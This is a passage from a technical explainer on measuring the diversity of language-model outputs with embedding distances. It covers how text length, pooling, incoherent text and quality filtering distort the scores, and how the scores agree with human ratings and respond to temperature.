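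How much token vectors cancel when averaged depends on how far apart they are. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly averaging confuses texts whose token vectors are spread out differently, on a scale from 0 (no confusion) to 1 (the worst case). BERT scored 0.396, while GTE, an encoder made by training BERT contrastively, scored 0.018. GTE scored lower because its token vectors lie close together within each text, so averaging discards less.

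Contrastive training does not always help this much. MPNet improved only from 0.117 to 0.100 when trained into all-mpnet-base-v2, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored worse than the model it came from. These results concern lost information rather than length, but they suggest one reason encoders react to length so differently.

### Length or mixed content?

Longer texts also tend to have more varied content, and this might matter more than their length. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that embeddings crowd together mainly when meaning changes within individual texts, which they call *semantic shift*.

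A simplified model of pooling shows why mixing would matter. Suppose that every text is the average of $k$ sentence vectors of length 1. Two sentences from the same text have a similarity of $r$, and two sentences from different texts have a similarity of $s$. The dot product of two text vectors is then $s$, and the mean-vector identity gives their squared length, so their cosine similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) r}.$$

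If $s$ is 0.4, two single sentences have a similarity of 0.4. Extending each text to ten sentences can have very different effects:

- **Repeating one sentence ten times** ($r = 1$) leaves the similarity at 0.4.
- **Writing ten sentences on one subject** ($r = 0.6$) raises it to 0.63.
- **Combining ten unrelated sentences** ($r = 0.4$) raises it to 0.87.

All three texts are equally long, so in the model, the whole difference comes from their content. Real encoders are more complicated, because each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it.

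Gao and colleagues tested the idea on scientific abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using the encoders bge-large, e5-large and mpnet. They lengthened each sentence by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the same collection. With all three encoders, mean pairwise distance fell least for repetition and most for random sentences. On the abstracts with bge-large, it fell about three times as much for ten-sentence texts made from random sentences as for ten-fold repetitions.

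This is good evidence that mixing matters, since the texts had the same number of sentences. It doesn't show that length has no effect, because repetition also lowered the distance a little. The measure of semantic shift itself depends on length. It multiplies the average distance between a text's sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences, and that sum grows with every new sentence that differs from the one before it.

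Repetition can have a much larger effect on an encoder trained only on short texts. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the small model MiniLM on pairs of questions that averaged 14 tokens. The trained model gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times, which added no content, raised the similarity to 0.42. In tests on a larger set of sentences, repetition raised similarity in the trained model but lowered it in the original one.

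Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads embeddings out only within the range of lengths seen in training. That could help explain why encoders differ, but text repeated a hundred times is unlike any normal answer.

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that the embeddings of longer texts collapse into a narrow space, and proposes another cause: attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The paper suggests that attention smooths out differences between tokens more strongly as the text gets longer. If so, some of the crowding happens before pooling, and length itself contributes to it.

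Liu and Shu's tests can't show whether similarity rises because longer comments have more words or because they make more points. Truncating a comment keeps its author and topic but removes much of its content. The first ten words may contain little more than "I think you're missing the point here, because", while 150 words may include an argument, an example and a concession. The placebo has the same limitation, since comments of equal length probably contain about the same amount of content.

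Mixing can't explain all of their results. Every encoder processed the same truncated comments, yet similarity rose by 0.16 with BGE and hardly changed with mpnet, so the encoder must matter too.

A better test would vary length and content separately. Writers could make one or four points in 50 or 200 words, on the same set of topics. Similarity should rise with word count at a fixed number of points if length is the cause, and with the number of points at a fixed word count if the cause is mixing several points. Texts made by repeating sentences or combining them at random approximate this design, but natural writing would be more convincing.

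How to interpret a length-corrected score depends on why longer answers score as more similar. Suppose a model gives short answers about the causes of the First World War, each naming a different cause. After further training, it gives long answers that all list the same five causes. The long answers have more content in common, and a correction for length could hide this. If the similarity comes only from the extra words, the correction removes an error. Researchers should therefore report both the raw and the corrected scores.

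### Why subtracting the mean vector doesn't work

If a shared direction causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to subtract the mean vector from every embedding. This is called centring. On its own it changes nothing, because moving all the points by the same amount leaves the distances between them the same:

$$\lVert (z_i - m) - (z_j - m) \rVert = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert.$$

For vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so centring doesn't change a score based on these distances either. It changes the score only if researchers then rescale each vector to length 1, as they usually do to compute cosines again.

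Rescaling doesn't remove the influence of length. In the truncation test with DeBERTa, the similarity after centring was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short comments lie in one region away from the overall mean and very long comments in another, so comments within each group remain similar after the mean is subtracted. Length also affected directions other than the one that centring weakens. In the centred Reddit data, the five strongest remaining directions accounted for 85% of the similarity and still followed comment length closely.

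Rescaling can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received ideas from a language model. With all three encoders, stories by writers who saw one AI idea were more alike than stories by writers who had no help, but appeared less alike after centring and rescaling.

The reversal happened because the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean. Subtracting the mean left them with short vectors, and rescaling these to length 1 magnified small differences between the stories. A model with very typical answers could get a misleadingly high diversity score in the same way.

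### Checking a score for length

Researchers rarely control for length. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenisation or diversity. Twelve of these compared different periods, and Liu and Shu could not verify that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. They rated six of the 12 at medium or higher risk of error from this, although checking whether the results are wrong would require the original data.

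They rated none of the 14 single-period studies that used sentence encoders or commercial embedding services as at risk. That seems lenient, because their own test shows that BGE can be very sensitive to length, so a comparison between a brief model and a wordy one could be misleading even within one period.

Four checks can show whether length might explain a difference between two models:

1. **Report the lengths.** Give the median and range of response lengths for each model next to its diversity score. If the lengths are almost the same, length is an unlikely explanation.

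2. **Compare responses of similar length.** Liu and Shu sorted comments into five bins, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They computed the mean similarity within each bin and averaged the five results with equal weight. They required at least five comments in every bin, which a set of ten responses can't provide. With small sets, researchers can use two or three bins, keep only pairs that answer the same prompt and fall in the same bin, and average over many prompts. The bin boundaries and weights must be the same for both models.

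3. **Score truncated responses.** Cut every response to the same number of words and compute the score again. This makes the lengths equal but measures only the openings. If a model starts every answer by restating the question, the truncated score will understate its variety.

4. **Build a length-only placebo.** Replace each response with one of similar length from both models' combined answers to the same prompt, without using any answer twice in a set. Repeat this many times and compute the difference between the two models' placebo sets. If the placebo difference is nearly as large as the real one, length could account for most of the result.

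The placebo requires no new embeddings, but it works only if the two models' answers overlap in length. If every answer from one model is longer than every answer from the other, each replacement will come from the same model as the original. The placebo will then reproduce the real difference perfectly, whatever its cause. Comparing within bins fails too, because no bin contains answers from both models. Researchers would have to truncate the answers or ask both models for new ones of a set length, and asking for a set length may change what the answers include.

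### Outputs too long for the encoder

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and many programs cut off longer texts without warning. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 uses only the first 384 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. Two long essays with the same introduction and opposite conclusions could therefore get identical embeddings. Researchers should report how many responses exceed the limit.

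The usual alternative is to split a long response into chunks, embed each one and average the vectors. *Structure Liberates* (Mooney, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure the diversity of research plans written by language models. Each model wrote five plans for each of 100 sets of scientific papers, and the plans averaged between about 11,000 and 17,000 characters. The researchers embedded the plans with jina-embeddings-v3, splitting and averaging any that exceeded its input limit, and computed the mean similarity within each group of five.

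The study compared models trained on "hindsight" plans, which reconstruct how researchers might have reached a known result, with models trained on "foresight" plans, which propose new directions freely. For the 32-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3, hindsight training gave a mean similarity of 0.778, compared with 0.872 for foresight training, so the hindsight plans were more varied.

Length probably doesn't explain this result. The hindsight plans were longer (about 14,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 12,000 for the others), which would make them look less varied with many encoders. For a smaller version of Qwen3, the two kinds of plan differed in length by less than 5%, and the gap between their scores was about the same size (0.796 compared with 0.884).

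Averaging chunks is another round of pooling, so it can create its own length effect. In the simplified model above, with $s = 0.4$ and $r = 0.6$, two responses of two chunks each have a similarity of 0.5, while two responses of eight chunks each have a similarity of 0.62, even though the chunks are no more alike. Splitting every response into the same number of chunks avoids this difference, but longer responses will then have longer chunks.

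Gao and colleagues recommend splitting texts where the meaning shifts instead of at a fixed length. This keeps unrelated material in separate chunks, which is useful for search. It solves only part of the problem for a diversity score, because averaging the chunk embeddings mixes the material again.

Mooney and colleagues also used two methods that compare chunks without averaging them into one vector. Chunked BERTScore finds the best match for each chunk among the other response's chunks and averages the match scores, giving longer chunks more weight. Sentence Mover's Similarity computes the smallest total distance one response's chunk vectors must move to match the other's. Hindsight plans scored as the most varied under both methods in all eight model families tested, so the result doesn't depend on averaging chunk vectors.

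Methods that match chunks can also give longer responses higher similarity scores, because each chunk in one response has more chances to find a close match when the other response has more chunks. The four checks are just as necessary for these methods as for a single averaged vector.

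## Screening out incoherent and degenerate text

Incoherent answers can raise an embedding-distance score, so a model that writes badly may look more inventive than one that writes well. Suppose one model gives four sensible proposals for easing rush-hour traffic, while another gives one sensible proposal, a soup recipe, part of a legal notice and a nonsensical sentence about traffic lights. The second set would probably score higher, even though it is much less useful.

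Degenerate text is scrambled, nonsensical or stuck in repetition. Base models tend to produce more of it than finished chat models, so training can appear to remove more diversity than it does.

### What nonsense and scrambling do to the score

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) deliberately wrote bad sentences and measured how diverse they looked. They used the 1,497 test items of CommonGen, a dataset in which each item is a short list of everyday concepts, such as *dog, throw, frisbee, catch*. The task is to write a sentence that uses all the concepts in an item and describes a plausible scene.

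Language models wrote a normal set of four sentences for each item. Zhang and colleagues then made several altered versions:

- **Paraphrased:** rewordings of the remaining sentences replace one or two of the four.
- **Nonsensical:** a model writes new, grammatical sentences that defy common sense. In one, a frisbee throws the dog into the sky to catch the stars.
- **Noun-shuffled:** the nouns and pronouns in each normal sentence trade places, as in "The frisbee catches the it after I throw dog."
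- **Word-shuffled:** all the words in each normal sentence are in random order, as in "catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after."

The table gives the average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo. The encoder was SimCSE, which learned by contrast. The word-overlap score is one minus self-BLEU, so higher means more diverse in both columns. (The paper multiplies both scores by 100.)

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Word-overlap score |
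|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.268 | 0.795 |
| One paraphrase | 0.220 | 0.734 |
| Two paraphrases, of different sentences | 0.200 | 0.642 |
| Two paraphrases, of the same sentence | 0.175 | 0.633 |
| Nonsensical | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| Noun-shuffled | 0.288 | 0.891 |
| Word-shuffled | 0.276 | 0.968 |

The score correctly fell, by up to 35%, as paraphrases replaced original sentences. But nonsensical sentences raised it by 57%, a bigger change than turning half the set into repeats caused. GPT-4o rated the nonsensical sentences at least as good as human-written ones in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% for the normal sentences.

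Shuffling words hardly changed the mean pairwise distance but pushed the word-overlap score close to its maximum. Nonsense raised the distance but hardly changed the word-overlap score. Since each score misses one of these problems, a set that scores high on only one of them is worth reading to check for incoherent text.

Switching to the Vendi Score doesn't help, because it uses the same similarities. If every pair in a set of four is 0.268 apart, the Vendi Score is 2.1, and if every pair is 0.420 apart, it is 2.6. The paper's Vendi figures for nonsensical sets are unusable because they rise from 2.59 to 2.63 as the order goes from 0.5 to 1, and under the formula the effective number cannot rise with the order.

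### Why fluent nonsense scores higher than scrambled words

The most likely explanation is vocabulary. The normal frisbee sentences mention little besides the dog, the frisbee and the throwing, while the nonsensical ones add stars, the moon, dreams, a party, breakfast and sunlight. An encoder that separates texts by subject will place the nonsensical sentences further apart because they mention more things. That placement is reasonable in a sense, but the greater distance doesn't mean there is a wider range of good answers.

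Shuffling adds no new words, so all four word-shuffled sentences still contain a dog, a frisbee, a throw and a catch, and word order seems to have little effect on the embeddings. The noun-shuffled sets support this explanation. Their sentences make no sense either, but they reuse the original words, and their score rose by only 0.020, compared with 0.152 for the nonsensical sets. Shuffling might also give all the sentences a shared "garbled" quality that pulls their vectors together and hides some of the difference. Shuffling the words of the nonsensical sentences would help separate the two effects. If vocabulary is the cause, their score should stay near 0.42.

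Guo and colleagues scored the stories that the model OLMo wrote at each stage of its training. Before training, OLMo produced random tokens, and its lexical diversity was extremely high. Diversity measured with Sentence-BERT started lower and rose as the model learned to write. Pooling may be part of the reason, since averaging many unrelated tokens gives much the same vector each time. An embedding-distance score may therefore be most reliable on pure gibberish and least reliable on text that is fluent but wrong.

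### Agreement with a judge on bad text

Zhang and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict all this. Embedding-based scores agreed with an LLM judge about 80% of the time on low-quality sets from GPT-4-turbo. They conclude that these scores are reliable for both good and bad text.

When asked which of two sets was more diverse, the judge, GPT-4o, chose the second in 87% of cases, even though the researchers had randomized the order. They therefore had it rate each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared the averages. Five people with linguistic training then compared 70 pairs of sets, and the judge's preferences matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. The people agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

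The results don't contradict each other, because the judge only compared sets from the same quality level. An encoder can rank two bad sets sensibly and still place both above a good one. The test never compared incoherent sets with coherent ones, which is the comparison that matters when one model is less coherent than another.

Much of the encoder's 80% agreement with the judge on low-quality pairs may come from a shared tendency to rate fluent nonsense as more diverse than shuffled words. Self-BLEU, which on average scores shuffled sets as more diverse than nonsensical ones, agreed with the judge on only 28% of these pairs. This suggests that the judge usually rated the nonsensical sets as more diverse, as the encoder did.

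The agreement also varied widely. For mean pairwise distance on low-quality sets, it was 87% with sentences by Qwen2.5-14B and 70% with sentences by Llama 3.1 8B. On ComVE, a task in which models explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, all the embedding-based scores agreed with the judge on 38% to 39% of low-quality pairs, which is worse than guessing. We can't tell whether the scores or the judge were wrong, because the 70 pairs that people checked were all high-quality. Having people judge every pair wouldn't fully solve this, because human ratings of diversity also tend to mix in quality.

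### Counting only outputs that pass a quality test

One remedy is to ignore variety among bad outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, define *effective semantic diversity* as variety among outputs that meet a quality standard. For $K$ outputs to the same prompt, the simplest version is

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid outputs}}{K}.$$

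They tested it on computer programs, where a machine can check both validity and meaning. They took 108 competition problems and removed the question, leaving only a description of the input, such as rows of four numbers. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, which could do anything with that input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test input.

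Suppose that models X and Y each write 32 programs. Eight of X's programs work, and each does something different. Y writes 30 working programs that do 12 different things. X's working programs are more varied, but Y's effective diversity is 12/32, or 0.375, compared with 8/32, or 0.25, for X, and someone collecting useful programs would get more from Y.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models with preference-tuned models, which are trained on judgements about which answers are better. The preference-tuned models were 2.29 standard deviations less diverse when measured with CodeBERTScore, an encoder-based similarity for code, but 1.29 more diverse in effective diversity. The size of the first difference is doubtful because a table of individual results in the appendix conflicts with the main analysis and shows lower embedding diversity for the base models.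 Both sets of figures show higher effective diversity for the preference-tuned models.

The gain came from having more working programs. Shypula and colleagues also compared preference-tuned models with models that had only learned to imitate example answers. The preference-tuned models produced valid programs much more often, but those programs were more repetitive, by 1.31 standard deviations.

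Stories have no test inputs, so Shypula and colleagues had an LLM judge rate each story's quality $V$ from 0 to 1 and the similarity of each pair. The effective distance between two stories is then

$$d_{ij} = V_i \, V_j \, (1 - \text{similarity}_{ij}).$$

They used 100 writing prompts. The averages below are for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt without examples. The similarity ratings came from the judge, not from an encoder.

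| Version | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trained on example answers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The base model ranks first on unweighted diversity but last when diversity is weighted by quality. Quality has a strong influence because it enters the formula twice. The preference-tuned model has only about a third of the base model's unweighted diversity, but its quality is 2.8 times as high, which multiplies its effective distance by about eight.

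The comparison between preference tuning and training on examples is less settled. Preference tuning leads by 1.54 standard deviations in the statistical test across all the models, but the table shows a near tie, and other individual results are mixed. In a second, smaller set of story prompts, the lead was only about 0.6.

The same weighting works with an encoder if cosine similarity replaces the judge's ratings. If a share $v$ of a model's outputs is valid and the valid ones have a mean pairwise distance of $d$, the effective distance is about $v^2 d$. A model with $v = 0.5$ and $d = 0.4$ gets 0.10, and one with $v = 0.95$ and $d = 0.2$ gets 0.18. It is best to report $v$ and $d$ separately as well, because a researcher asking whether training narrowed a model's ideas needs $d$, while someone who wants fifty usable story plots needs the combined figure.

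The main definition and the appendix disagree on how the pairwise version for programs treats a pair with one valid and one invalid output, so it is worth checking which rule applies before reusing it. The main definition counts such a pair as fully different, while the appendix counts it as zero. For two identical working programs and two that crash, the main definition gives 4/6, or 0.67, although there is only one usable idea. The appendix version gives 0, which is more sensible.

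### Weighting surprise by coherence

Judges cost money and programs are a special case, so a general score would ideally include its own quality test. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) attempts this without an encoder, using only the probabilities that a base model gives to text. A text with probability $P$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 P$ bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. Dividing the surprise by the text's length in bytes (about one per English letter) gives a rate in bits per byte.

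The score combines two such rates:

- **Conditional surprise** ($a_n$) is the surprise per byte of the last response after the base model has read the prompt and all the other responses, averaged over many random orders. If the responses repeat one another, the last one is easy to predict and $a_n$ is low.
- **Coherence** ($C$) depends on each response's surprise per byte given only the prompt, $h_i$. It is high when the responses are easy to predict individually.

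$$C = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i}, \qquad \text{score} = C \times a_n$$

Random characters would score as very diverse on conditional surprise alone, because nothing helps to predict them. Their coherence is close to zero, so the product of conditional surprise and coherence is too.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on five kinds of artificial sets, each with ten responses. The coherent set with several formats, such as a recipe, a poem and some code, should have ranked first.

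| Set | $C$ (Qwen2.5-3B) | $a_n$ (Qwen2.5-3B) | Score (Qwen2.5-3B) | Score (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Several formats, words scrambled | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Several formats, coherent | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| One format, paraphrases | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Coherent and incoherent mixed | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

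The score ranked random characters and paraphrases correctly, but with both base models the mixed set scored highest by a wide margin. With Qwen2.5-3B, scrambled text also scored higher than coherent text. These failures matter because a weak model is likely to produce a mixture of good and garbled answers.

The formula shows why this happens. If the responses don't help to predict one another, $a_n$ is about the same as the average surprise $h$, so the score is roughly $h \times 2^{-h}$, which rises until $h$ reaches $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44 bits per byte, and then falls. Under Qwen2.5-3B, the coherent responses had an average surprise of 0.78 bits per byte without the other responses in context. Garbling a few of them raises the average towards 1.44, so the score can go up.

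Khoriaty and colleagues suggest raising $C$ to a higher power so that incoherence lowers the score more, though they haven't tested this. Based on the averages in the table, the power would have to be above four for the coherent set to score higher than the mixed one with Qwen2.5-3B. They also make a more practical suggestion, which is to report how much surprise varies between the responses in a set. This spread was largest for the mixed sets with both base models, so a large spread can be a sign that a high score comes from a few garbled answers.

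They also applied the score to OLMo 2, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, with the responses to each prompt cut to equal length. On 150 general requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after training on example answers and 0.281 at the end of training. A Sentence-BERT score also fell. The base model still scored highest despite the penalty for incoherence, whereas Shypula and colleagues found that base models scored lower than trained ones once quality was counted.

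The tasks and the standards of quality both differ. Coherence here means that a base model assigns the text a high probability, and fluent text that ignores the request can still score fairly well. Shypula and colleagues required a working program or a good story. A coherence term can remove gibberish, but it may keep much of the irrelevant text that makes a base model look diverse.

### Do filters remove good but unusual answers?

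The main objection to any quality test is that it may discard the answers that make a set diverse. A judge might consider a story told entirely through shopping receipts badly structured, or mistake a rare but sound solution for an error. If the filter tends to reject unfamiliar writing, the filtered score will understate a creative model's range.

Some evidence supports this concern. Guo and colleagues found that varied sentence structure often went with lower scores on automatic quality measures. One explanation they offer is that these measures do not capture the value of such variation.

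Measures based on predictability are especially likely to penalize coherent but unusual writing. Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that some dramatic or very specific story endings by human writers were less predictable to the base model than typical endings. A coherence term would lower the scores of those endings. For 90% of the human-written responses they scored with Qwen2.5-3B, surprise was between 0.65 and 2.20 bits per byte. Some ordinary human writing is therefore past the 1.44 peak, where being more original can lower the score.

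The best way to answer the objection that screening removes unusual outputs is to use a minimal test. Shypula and colleagues required only that a program run and return something. They didn't check for an expected answer, so a strange program could pass as easily as a conventional one.

It is harder to tell with stories whether the filter rejects good but unusual answers. In their second set of story prompts, Shypula and colleagues told the judge to reward originality and the avoidance of clichés, as one of six criteria. That should help, but they didn't test whether the judge can recognise originality. Weighting by quality is also gentler than a strict cut-off, because an odd story that scores 0.6 still counts partially. Researchers can check whether a filter is too strict by reading a sample of the rejected answers and seeing if many are good.

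### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes repeat the same phrase until they reach the length limit. An embedding-distance score compares whole outputs, so it doesn't directly detect repetition within one. In the simplified pooling model from the section on length, repeating a sentence leaves a text's vector unchanged, so four outputs that each repeat a different sentence forty times would get the same diversity score as the four sentences written once.

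Xiao and colleagues' test showed that real encoders react to repetition, but not consistently. The encoder's input limit may also cut the text off before the repetition begins, in which case an answer that makes sense for a page and then repeats itself for three more will look normal.

A predictability filter can't catch loops, because after a few repetitions a language model can predict the rest almost perfectly. If a looping output averages 0.1 bits per byte, its coherence is 0.93, far above the 0.59 of the coherent sets in the table. A filter that used only $C$ would therefore keep such loops, although the full product would still be low for a set of them because $a_n$ would be low.

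Loops are easy to find by computing distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the number of words, for each output separately. If a model repeats a sentence of five different words forty times, the output has 200 words but only five different two-word sequences, so its distinct-2 is 5/200, or 0.025. A normal text of that length would score many times higher because most of its two-word sequences occur only once. Distinct-2 falls as texts get longer, so the cut-off should come from normal outputs of similar length. Outputs that stop only at the length limit are also worth checking.

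### Applying a screen

The screen should run before the diversity score and use the same rules for every model. A sensible order is to remove loops with the word count, then have a judge or a program reject answers that are incoherent or ignore the prompt. The judge's instructions should state that unusual answers are acceptable, and they shouldn't ask for a comparison of two sets, because GPT-4o favors whichever comes second.

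Filtering leaves some models with fewer answers than others. This doesn't bias the mean pairwise distance, but the mean becomes unstable with very few answers. The Vendi Score, however, depends on the number of answers because it can't exceed that number. To compare a model that has nine valid answers to a prompt with one that has four, researchers can draw four at random from the nine, compute the score, and average over many draws.

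A paper should give the share of each model's outputs that screening removed, along with the diversity score before and after screening. If a base model's lead over a chat model disappears after screening, the removed text accounted for the lead. If the lead remains, the researchers should repeat the comparison with a stricter and a looser cut-off to check whether the result depends on the cut-off.

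## Checking the score against human ratings and word-overlap scores

On short, coherent texts, embedding-distance scores detect differences in content far better than word-overlap scores do, and almost as well as people. The best evidence comes from sets of responses that people deliberately wrote to be either varied or repetitive. Zhang and colleagues also found 80% agreement with an LLM judge on low-quality text, but this is weaker evidence because a judge can make the same mistakes as an encoder.

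### Five answers, or one answer five ways

Tevet and Berant ran this test on three tasks. Crowd workers wrote the last sentence of a short story, replied to a Reddit comment, or continued a sentence from its first three words. Each worker first wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 paraphrase sets for each task.

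One prompt was a question about what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes. The responses in the varied set, which included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", differed in both content and wording. The paraphrase set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull," which differ only in wording.

Ten other workers then rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and Tevet and Berant averaged the ratings. They computed the rank correlation between each score and the set's true class, varied or paraphrased. In this design, even a perfect score can't reach 1, because every set in a class has the same label. If every varied set scored above every paraphrase set, the correlation would be $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.87. A correlation $\rho$ therefore converts into something easier to interpret, the chance that the score ranks a random varied set above a random paraphrase set:

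$$\text{chance of correct order} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{0.87}\right)$$

The table shows the correlations, with this chance in brackets. Distinct-n is an average over sequences of one to five words.

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.85 (99%) | 0.63 (86%) | 0.78 (95%) |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 (94%) | 0.59 (84%) | 0.68 (89%) |
| Distinct-n | 0.57 (83%) | 0.34 (70%) | 0.33 (69%) |

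Sentence-BERT is much closer to the human raters than to distinct-n on all three tasks. On replies, it differs from the human raters by only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance with 200 sets.

The test is also easy for an encoder. It compares extremes, while two language models might differ only in whether they offer four ideas or five. The responses are single sentences by native English speakers, so long or incoherent text can't distort the scores. This version of Sentence-BERT was also trained partly on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, so it had learned a task close to recognising paraphrases.

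### A harder version of the test

Distinct-n did better than chance because the varied sets also had somewhat more varied wording. Tevet and Berant note that it is almost impossible to change what a text says without changing its words. So an encoder could do well partly by responding to differences in wording.

To separate the two, they collected 6,000 sets in the same way, a dataset called McDiv. They then selected 3,000 of these, McDiv_nuggets, so that distinct-n had no correlation with the true class. Khoriaty and colleagues list Sentence-BERT's results on both:

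| Task | McDiv | McDiv_nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Replies | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Completions | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Sentence-BERT lost some accuracy on every task, so part of its success came from differences that also appear in the wording. But it still ranked 81% to 92% of pairs correctly when distinct-n did no better than chance. This is the clearest evidence that an embedding-distance score can measure content diversity and not just word choice. Human ratings were still better on a sample of the harder replies, correlating with the true class at 0.70, compared with 0.60 for Sentence-BERT.

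Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the workers' sets, which differ in more than diversity. They measured how hard each story ending was for a language model to predict from the story alone. In McDiv_nuggets, endings from paraphrase sets averaged 1.15 bits of surprise per byte, compared with 0.98 for endings from varied sets. This gap can't come from diversity, because they scored each ending without showing the model the others. The gap persisted among endings of similar length, except the longest.

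They suggest that workers tended to choose their most specific or dramatic ending to rephrase. One paraphrase set, for a story about a tied basketball game, includes the ending "He scored winner." The rephrasing itself might also be responsible, since someone restating the same event five times may run out of natural wordings. Comparing the chosen endings with their paraphrases would show which explanation is right.

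The flaw matters most for scores based on predictability, including Khoriaty and colleagues' own surprise-times-coherence score, which ranked below Sentence-BERT on every task. The flaw probably did little to help Sentence-BERT, because the distance between two endings doesn't directly depend on how surprising each one is. The endings in paraphrase sets were also about six bytes shorter on average. Many encoders place shorter texts further apart, which would make the paraphrase sets look more diverse and the test harder.

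### How to collect human ratings

Human ratings are the usual standard for judging a diversity score, but people confuse diversity with quality. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets of outputs that were varied but badly written. Encoders have the opposite bias, since fluent nonsense raises an embedding-distance score. If a model writes badly, either bias could therefore explain a disagreement between the raters and the score.

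Tevet and Berant took three steps to reduce the problem. They had each worker first write a response to the prompt, to make sure the worker had read it. The worker then rated the quality of one response in the set, so that they could express an opinion about quality separately. Tevet and Berant also told workers to ignore quality when rating diversity. These steps are sensible and easy to carry out, but quality may still influence the diversity ratings.

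Their other findings are useful to anyone planning a similar study:

- **Rate whole sets.** Asking people to rate the similarity of every pair cost three times as much for sets of five replies. It also worked less well in a test where the sets came from a language model at different settings, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.81 for whole sets.
- **Keep sets small.** Raters struggled with more than ten responses.
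- **Collect enough ratings.** Results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.
- **Don't rely on raters to separate content from form.** Asking specifically about content gave almost the same results as asking about diversity in general. When asked about form, raters still tended to give higher ratings to the sets with varied content, especially for replies.

### Why temperature is a poor test

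Many researchers test a diversity score by checking whether it rises with temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks unlikely words. Tevet and Berant did this by generating sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and computing the rank correlation between temperature and each score.

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
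| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Distinct-n is the best of the three at detecting temperature, although it is the worst at detecting content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of the text rather than its meaning.

That conclusion fits the fact that temperature acts on one token at a time. But the human correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 suggest that people saw more than superficial changes. Some of the rise probably reflects the disappearance of exact repeats. For a story about a fire next door, the model wrote "It was a fire" four times out of five at a temperature of 0.25. At 1.1, the endings were more varied, but one was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." If raters marked down such sentences despite the instructions, that would also have weakened the human correlation with temperature.

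The ranking of the scores also depends on the type of correlation. For replies, Tevet and Berant report that a score based on shared word sequences rose steeply at low temperatures and then levelled off. Its linear correlation with temperature was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for human ratings and 0.75 for a BERT model trained to rate sentence similarity.

At extreme temperatures, the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds without a set topic. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the average embedding distance between independent conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

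Kong and colleagues interpret this as a loss of semantic exploration. Another explanation is that text generated at such a high temperature is close to gibberish, which can score low on embedding distance. In that case, a distance of 0.02 would be weak evidence of how many ideas the conversations contain.

A high correlation with temperature therefore shows only that a score responds to randomness in word choice. It is a reasonable check that the code works, but not evidence that the score measures differences in ideas.

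### Newer encoders and the problem of exact repeats

Tevet and Berant used an encoder from 2019, and newer ones might agree better with people. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) reused the sets and human ratings from the temperature test to try five encoders, from the original Sentence-BERT model to the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They didn't repeat the test with varied and paraphrased sets.

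Their main aim was to introduce a new formula, PLDiv. The version they used here links all the responses into one network with the smallest possible total distance, then adds up the squared lengths $w$ of the links:

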